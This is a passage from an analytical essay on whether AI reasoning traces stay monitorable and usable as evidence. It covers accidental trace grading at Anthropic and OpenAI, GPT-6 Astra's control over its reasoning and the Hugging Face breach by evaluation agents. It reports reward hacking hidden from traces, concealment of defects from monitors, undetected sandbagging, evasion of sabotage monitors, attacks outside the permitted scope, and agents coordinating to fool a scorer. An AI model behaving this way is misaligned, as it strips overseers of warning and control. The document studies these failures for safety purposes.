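Google has since reported a similar effect. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the visible reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while the vocabulary of hacking in the traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning that the trace did not mention them, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Training in general is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

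Monitors can also become less accurate when training puts no pressure on the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), trained small models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In another, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the result was valid Lean, so a meaningless statement would pass. In both, monitor accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the answer. The models wrote plausible reasoning and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse.

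Anwar and colleagues also tried to train in the opposite direction, by rewarding traces that are informative about the answer. For each task the model writes 16 attempts, and the training software calculates:

reward = log(probability of the answer given its own trace) − log(average probability of that answer given each of the 16 traces)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace but only 0.2 on average across the group, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after any of the traces, its own trace has added nothing specific, so the reward is zero. The researchers then adjust the reward for the length of the answer and cap the result. The method needs no monitor and no labels of bad behaviour.

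With this reward added, a model under pressure from a monitor stopped cheating on a coding task and never started cheating on the mathematics. On the Lean task it still cheated, but less. For a coding model that had learned to fool its monitor, the method also restored monitor accuracy to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning. A length penalty had shortened another model's traces from a median of 886 tokens to 256 and removed some of the reasoning behind its answers. Further training with the method recovered most of that reasoning but made the traces longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a later summary, reports that the method also helps monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded.

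These results are encouraging for monitoring, though most come from models far smaller than the commercial ones. They are less useful for records because, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, a trace can be informative about an answer by rationalising it or by containing part of it. If the approval limit was the real reason for the bracket price and the remark about the steel index was a cover story, the trace would still predict $47 very well. The reward is also a form of training pressure, since it depends on what the trace says, and a badly chosen setting can backfire. In one test, the weakest restraint on how far answers could drift cut the share of traces that mentioned being tested from 11.8% to 7.2%, while the strongest raised it to 28.1%.

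### The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had a policy against grading traces. Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 that December to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Four months later, it disclosed in its risk report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which are trained to score outputs by how much people would like them. The affected episodes covered graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

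Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of secret-keeping, the model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That rate is still low, but it suggests slightly more control over what the trace reveals. In another test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording. This is reassuring about one kind of concealment, but a model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning could also pass the test.

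Later models would not settle the matter either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. The accident might explain this, but its effect is hard to isolate because ordinary training can also increase this kind of control. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both do so.

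Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, was more concerned about how Anthropic had let this happen than about the damage. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent technical failure. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Traces from an older model, Opus 4, had also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided how much it cared about preventing that. Redwood praises the disclosure and accepts that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not rely heavily on readable traces. But it argues that a company that cannot control what its graders see may also fail to control something more dangerous.

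Redwood suggests that somebody could have found the larger fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contained a trace, a sample of 100 would have a 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance of including at least one, or about 99.98%. The earlier error had an exposure rate of 0.01%, so a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including a case, and a reviewer would need roughly 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. For faults that small, Redwood proposes an automatic test in which software alters the trace, leaves the rest of the attempt alone and checks whether the score changes.

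OpenAI had made this mistake too, although in the same article Redwood congratulated it on apparently having avoided it, partly because its models wrote so openly about misbehaving. OpenAI built a system to automatically detect when traces were being graded, ran it over past training runs and found that some graders had been reading the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written after OpenAI shared a draft of its findings, puts the affected share at 1.5% of attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

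OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Its main evidence was that graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that could not, and that the models' monitorability, measured with Guan and colleagues' tests, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found no difference in monitorability, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one of these involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

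Redwood mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had added for its reviewer. The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss an effect if showing the grader the trace changed 1% of the scores. Suppose the model mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked those attempts down. That would be only 15 attempts per million (the review's own figure is ten times too high), but if the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, it would amount to about 150 million tokens of training. The model might learn not to mention the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such remarks at perhaps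 3%.

According to the review, the analysis looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing details are favourable, but it would not convince one who assumes that OpenAI reported only what helped its case. One reason is that OpenAI would not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done, which it regards as commercially sensitive. If OpenAI ever relied on a GPT-5.4 trace in court, opposing lawyers would make the less favourable assumption, and they could ask for the information that Redwood did not get.

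Both companies needed records to establish any of this. OpenAI's scanner could find the old fault only because enough information about past training survived. A log of what an agent did for a customer would not have helped, because it doesn't record what a grader saw months earlier. The openness of the traces was also a poor guide to what the grader had seen, as Redwood's misplaced congratulations show.

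Redwood doubts that accidental grading is the main problem. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models leave more of their reasoning out of their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training pressure, but that most of this pressure is indirect. On his account, Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so training on answers affects both. In its review of OpenAI, Redwood also warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too heavily on direct grading. Anthropic's exposure problem continued after April. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes a section on reasoning exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

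### Whether legal exposure would lead companies to grade traces

Neither company appears to have exposed the traces on purpose, but using traces as records might give developers a reason to do so. A developer that is fined, or loses a court case or a sale, because of a damaging remark in a trace would benefit if its next model wrote traces that read better. It could get them by grading the traces, filtering the examples that teach the model how to reason, or showing outsiders less. If it grades them, the model may keep misbehaving without revealing it in its traces, and the people who monitor it would lose their warning.

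Good evidence supports the last step. Baker and colleagues produced the effect in an experiment, and Google's comparison suggests the same. The earlier steps are predictions about how companies would behave, with much less evidence to support them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has come closest to stating this worry officially. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, declines to recommend that developers disclose traces publicly, because disclosure would create outside pressure to "sanitize" them. Korbak and colleagues had held back from recommending visible traces for a similar reason. Both were writing about publicity more than lawsuits, and the brief gives no example of a company that yielded to the pressure. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to keep traces private, so the argument deserves some caution.

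Companies do hide and filter traces, but they give different reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI tightened access to reasoning to stop competitors from training models on it. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the success rate of attacks that extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer's software edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic used filters that could read the traces on some of the worked examples it used for Mythos Preview. It presents this as an exception to its training policy and doesn't connect it with legal risk.

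These cases show that developers can shape visible reasoning and that ordinary commercial motives can be enough to make them do it, but not that liability would add much to those motives. Outsiders would also have difficulty detecting a decision driven by liability, since a company that trained its model to avoid incriminating remarks would have little reason to announce it.

A developer that hides its traces in response to legal risk can still monitor them, so hiding would mostly hurt customers and investigators. O'Shei objects to hiding traces because customers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what went wrong in long automated jobs. Grading would also hurt the developer's own monitoring, so a developer that thought this through would prefer hiding traces to grading them.

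Legal exposure could also encourage developers to keep traces candid. A trace can clear a developer as well as incriminate it, and a court has more reason to believe a trace if nobody trained the model to make it look good. Grading leaves evidence too, and an instruction to penalise remarks about approvals would probably look worse in court than the remarks themselves. A developer that cleaned up its traces could lose evidence that its systems are safe. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that its systems are safe enough to train or use. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that more capable systems must remain open to scrutiny. If courts agreed, a model whose traces contained nothing useful could itself become a liability. Much depends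 on who pays when an agent causes harm, because a developer has less reason to clean up traces if its customers pay.

One experiment suggests that traces could change without anybody deciding to change them. Anwar and colleagues reproduced a study of a customer-support agent for a fictional company. The model first learned from documents that set out a policy of concealing product defects. It then learned from documents about a monitor that looked for signs of concealment in its reasoning and could have it shut down. None of these documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the trace. Even so, the model stopped acknowledging the defects in its reasoning. It denied them outright in 75.7% of cases, and the monitor's accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 97.8% for the original model. (Training with the informativeness reward reversed both changes.)

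A claimant suing a company would want to find a trace in which the company's agent acknowledges a defect it is concealing. If courts begin to quote traces, judgments and news reports about them will reach the training data of later models and might have a similar effect. This is speculative, and ordinary news coverage would be a far weaker influence than the documents in the experiment, which were written for the purpose, contained threats of shutdown and were used after the model had already been trained in concealment.

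### What a ban on grading would need

One reply to the liability argument is that a rule could forbid developers from grading traces and require them to keep training records that an auditor can check. Developers would still dislike embarrassing traces, but they would no longer be allowed to respond by grading them, which is the response that does the most damage to monitoring.

Existing commitments are weaker than such a rule. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train traces to "look nice". It also asks them to publish monitorability evaluations and use the scores when deciding on training data and model design. But it allows other considerations to override these recommendations, including process supervision, in which a grader rewards sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. The Forum accepts that process supervision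 might turn out to be the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read traces or internal activity, apart from the filtering and the technical error it disclosed. When its monitors find a problem, it looks for the underlying cause and tests the remedy on separate data. Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has held that traces should not be trained for policy compliance or user preferences, and it now has the automatic scanner to look for lapses. The accidents happened despite these positions, so a promise not to grade traces gives little assurance unless somebody checks the training process.

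What an auditor should check depends on how the pressure arrives:

| Source of pressure | Would a ban on grading stop it? | Record an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| A grader reads the trace | Yes | The exact input to each grader, with tests of whether editing the trace changes the score |
| Developers filter worked examples by their traces | Only if the ban covers filtering | The filter's instructions and the examples it removed |
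| A new model learns from an older model's transcripts | No | The origin of each set of examples, back through earlier models |
| Training on answers spills over into the trace | No | Monitorability results from several points in training |
| The reward penalises long traces | Only if the ban covers length | The formula for the reward |
| Training data describes monitors and their consequences | No | The training data |

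A ban would therefore block the route that Baker and colleagues tested but leave several others open. If Greenblatt is right that most of the pressure on Claude's traces is indirect, a developer could comply fully and still produce a model whose traces leave out a great deal. A strict ban would also prohibit the repair method that Anwar and colleagues propose, because that method rewards traces for their content. Requiring developers to disclose every reward that depends on the trace, with monitorability results from before and after, would permit such repairs and still expose a developer that was training its model to sound innocent.

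Commercial secrecy is a practical obstacle, but an auditor could see the records in confidence. Redwood cites the independent evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as an example of the outside scrutiny it wants. OpenAI also added answers to its post after Redwood complained that crucial information was missing.

Training records can embarrass a company too, so they create some of the same temptation as traces. But software logs what the grader received, and reinforcement learning on the model can't make that log more flattering. A developer could still avoid the embarrassment by not keeping the log, so a ban on grading would also have to require developers to keep it.

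## GPT-6 Astra and models that write down less of their reasoning

A model may also leave something out of its trace because it never needed to write it down. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. Two days earlier, a news report had drawn attention to a design that lets a model do more computation between words.

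### Looping through the same layers

An ordinary language model passes text through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped Transformer uses a technique called recurrent depth, sending its internal state back through some or all of its layers several times before it writes the next token, with no readable output between passes.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model. It has 22 layers and uses each twice, so every token gets 44 layers' worth of processing. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model but requires storing only about half as many layer weights. A looped model can still write a trace, but it does more computation before each word.

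Estimates of the savings vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka cites a study that held computing, model size and memory roughly equal and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training.

The claim that Astra is looped comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which relied on a person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not mention looping, and Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited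 the technique to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses it to some extent. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed. The number of loops is guesswork. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted before the release, suggests three or four.

### Better behaviour and less informative traces

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the behaviour and monitorability of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which are in the last row of this table.

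| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks with a minor flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs whose trace showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Instructions about the trace that the model obeyed, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

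For the coding tasks, OpenAI took conversations from its staff's work and had each model write the next turn, using simulated tools. A serious flag marks behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol but searched for login credentials more often.

Some of that improvement could be unreal, because OpenAI's production monitoring reads traces as well as actions and may miss more when the traces reveal less. But to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol, which is unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data. The model's awareness of being tested is a harder problem. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags when it excluded tasks where either model's trace showed such awareness, but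 a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a task in which Sol had done so in 36%. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of good alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was in a test.

In Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read only the trace generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap largely closed at the longer lengths in several tests but persisted in two. One of these two tests covered destructive actions. In the other, a patient's own guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the trace gave reasons that seemed independent of the guess.

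In that medical test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's guess more often than Sol's did. Young had found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose traces often mentioned hints that their answers left out. An investigator therefore needs both the trace and the answer, and can't assume that the trace reveals more.

When given an impossible coding task, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to call its own a way around the rules. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate, but a reader of the file could easily miss the workaround. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although in one test this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. Monitors that saw everything did somewhat worse with Astra.

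AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs. Customers never see the raw reasoning, so if summaries also go missing in ordinary use, they could lose most of their record of a long job even when the model wrote out its reasoning in full.

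All these figures describe GPT-6 Astra as of September 2026 and may not hold for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Control over the trace

Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models could barely control their traces. It gave 13 models ordinary problems and instructed them to reason in a certain way, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted in the trace that they were failing but continued to fail. Control weakened as models reasoned for longer, and one open model's compliance rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that cannot change its trace on request probably cannot disguise it either.

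Astra's control rate was 60.9%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking on traces of the same length, and its control rose during reinforcement learning. In a separate test by AISI, Astra obeyed the constraint on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to name an official from a nickname while thinking about anything except the question. Astra filled its trace with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace could be authentic and unaltered, yet contain nothing about how the model reached its answer.

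Low control over reasoning may never have been universal among models. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model as of October, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist. Astra's control is also oddly limited, since it apparently could not make its reasoning easier to monitor when OpenAI asked it to.

### Tests that told the model to evade

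The most worrying results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. These tests measure what the model can do when told to, which may differ from what it would do without such instructions.

In one test, OpenAI told the models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the traces caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a software benchmark, the same monitor caught none of Astra's. Part of OpenAI's production monitoring, which could also see the actions, caught 2.1%. Seeing the actions gives a monitor little help because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or held back. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

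Sabotage was easier to catch. A specialised monitor caught almost all of Astra's attempts when it could read the whole transcript. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team.

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not tell it to hide anything. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed attacks that it had always caught when Astra had not been told it was being monitored. A monitor that could see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

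Astra also failed to conceal work that required extended reasoning. OpenAI asked it to work secretly on mathematics problems during a programming job, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with the full transcript detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. This may understate the risk, because a model could write out the harmless parts of a plan, such as a calculation or a timetable, and leave only the incriminating step unwritten.

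### The dispute over the cause

The Information's report alarmed many safety researchers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood as saying the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless". Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because if one leading company uses a few loops, its competitors may use many more.

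In its system card, OpenAI says it is confident that neither architectural changes nor significant direct grading of traces caused the increase in control. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing" and gives three other reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, much of which developers have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing their reasoning down.

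Raschka also thinks looping is a minor factor. He argues that larger models generally need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, yet few people consider Sol much less interpretable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a pseudonymous post, collects evidence that the better a model is at predicting text after pre-training, the more it can later do without a reasoning trace.

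This explains short traces well, but it doesn't explain why Astra had more control than Sol over traces of the same length, or why it wrote less when it learned of a monitor. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. It did not single out Astra, so its earlier denial could still be correct. It also concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent, which would be true even if nobody used loops.

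### Measuring how much a model can do unwritten

Opaque serial depth is a proposed measure of how many sequential steps a model can carry out without writing anything readable. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it, and Redwood Research has proposed a more precise version. It treats the model as a network of simple operations and finds the longest chain that does not pass through text. Writing a token ends the chain and the next token starts a new one, so a longer trace does not increase the depth.

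For a standard Transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula, in which each logarithm is rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

The width is the number of values the model holds for each token. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and room for 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer would then contribute 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

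| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with a trace of any length | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same layers, looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| The same layers, looped four times | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as internal state, without text | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Among open-weight models that write a trace, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. The last row describes what researchers call neuralese, in which a model reasons at length in its own internal state, and the measure clearly separates it from current designs. A developer can also calculate the depth before training, while the design is still easy to change. But the depth doesn't reflect most training choices, and would stay the same even if a developer penalised every candid remark in a model's traces.

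The measure also helps in judging Pachocki's statement. A factor of two is small compared with the last row, but Redwood equates doubling depth through loops with years of ordinary growth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers let a model solve problems twice as long without a trace. At that rate, doubling the layers would let it solve problems about six times as long. AISI's figures for Sol and Astra differ by a factor of 8.6, and an outside test in *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found a factor of about four on chains of simple arithmetic.

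This comparison is rough. Repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one, and AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, so his statement does not show how its depth compares with Sol's. Even if Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, the amount of unwritten reasoning could still have increased a lot. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same analysis, argues that a depth limit must be very low to guarantee much. Greenblatt adds that Astra's depth might be a setting that OpenAI could easily raise.

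### Banning a design or requiring a test

*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate, compares a ban on architectures that allow long chains of unwritten reasoning with a rule requiring a tested level of monitorability. Under the debate's version of the monitorability rule, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed to complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after serious efforts to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that read the model's internal state.

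The test covers every cause of the problem, whether looping, graded traces or scale. A ban on looping would do nothing about an ordinary model that had become good enough to work without writing down its reasoning. The test also lets a company that fails choose whether to improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor.

Supporters of a ban reply that the test comes too late, because by then the company has paid for the model and wants to use it. Its staff will be under pressure to deploy the model, and will argue over whether the test was fair or a quick repair is good enough. Tests also cover only the misbehaviour that their designers thought of. A new architecture might do little harm at first but make unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation, and companies might depend on the architecture by the time the trend was clear. The proposal's author,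 however, thinks it would be easier to get a design withdrawn once there is hard evidence against it.

Astra shows the weakness of each rule. A ban on unlimited depth would have allowed it, if Pachocki's figure is right. A test based on sabotage might have allowed it too, since a monitor with the full transcript caught nearly every attempt. A test that included deliberate underperformance would probably have stopped it. Combining the rules would help, because a limit on depth can apply before training and a test can catch losses of monitorability from other causes afterwards. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

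Some people in the debate prefer that companies disclose their monitorability results and have a third party check them. This would be particularly useful to investigators, who need to know how much a given model could have done without writing down its reasoning.

### Short traces as records and as signals

For a task as simple as the bracket order, Astra's trace might contain only "Restocking brackets", or be empty. Tamper protection would then show only that nobody had altered the trace, and an investigator would have to explain the price cut from the action log alone.

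An empty file is also ambiguous, because the model may have written nothing, the provider may have failed to supply a summary, or somebody may have deleted the text. A company can distinguish the first case from the others if it stores the number of reasoning tokens the model used, which OpenAI's service reports. It should also store the reasoning-effort setting. Astra writes much less than Sol at medium effort, so a company that upgraded from Sol to Astra and kept that setting would get a shorter record and might not notice until it needed the missing detail.

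Monitoring can tolerate this loss better, provided that the monitor also sees the actions. Long tasks still leave long traces, as the secret mathematics problems did, and a company can pay for more reasoning when the stakes justify it. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Astra's traces can still contain valuable evidence. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to go out of bounds, every trace discussed what was within scope, though Astra often went ahead anyway. A monitor could have used those passages to stop an attack, and an investigator could have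 used them to show that Astra had considered the limits of its task before exceeding them.

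## The Hugging Face incident and the use of traces as evidence

In July 2026, two months before Astra's release, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was monitoring the agents' traces at the time, though they might have given enough warning to prevent the attack. Afterwards, outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts as evidence of what the agents had done and why.

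### The attack

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve data called a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on those tasks were responsible for most of what followed, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

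On 8 July, one stuck agent found that it could leave messages in a software repository that all the agents shared. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

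Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues there. They ran their own commands on its servers and took credentials and private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

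OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scorer that the agents had treated as a risk. It never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag.

### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI already had trace monitors on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company says its present system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first file agents extracted from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have come before an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July.

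The estimate is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it benefits from hindsight. OpenAI tuned the monitors in its later review to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and any monitor tuned on one incident will do well on that incident. Checks on tool calls were another missing source of warning. OpenAI has a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, and when the company tried it on some of the transcripts, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

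Someone also has to act on an alarm, and OpenAI had received several. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared repository as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call team nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or did not understand its importance.

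The June responders would have learned more about what the agents intended from a trace monitor. But the responders already knew about the message board and let the run continue, so it isn't clear that more information would have changed their decision.

The volume of alerts makes such decisions harder. The hypothetical monitor discussed earlier wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable runs. It would raise about 100 false alarms over 20,000 runs, which would take 50 hours to investigate at half an hour each. OpenAI now reviews millions of traces. Staff who have dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss an alert about a real problem.

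For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The pause rule would probably have stopped the June run. However, false alarms will now interrupt expensive research, which gives staff a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

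OpenAI also now requires trace monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use. These models write down less of their reasoning, so the wider coverage may yield less information per run than it would have in July.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted one of the questions outsiders were asking about the model, which only someone with the traces could begin to answer: "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

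OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the behaviour's origins in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and everything after 13 July.

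The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment. They received raw traces. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had been only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all.

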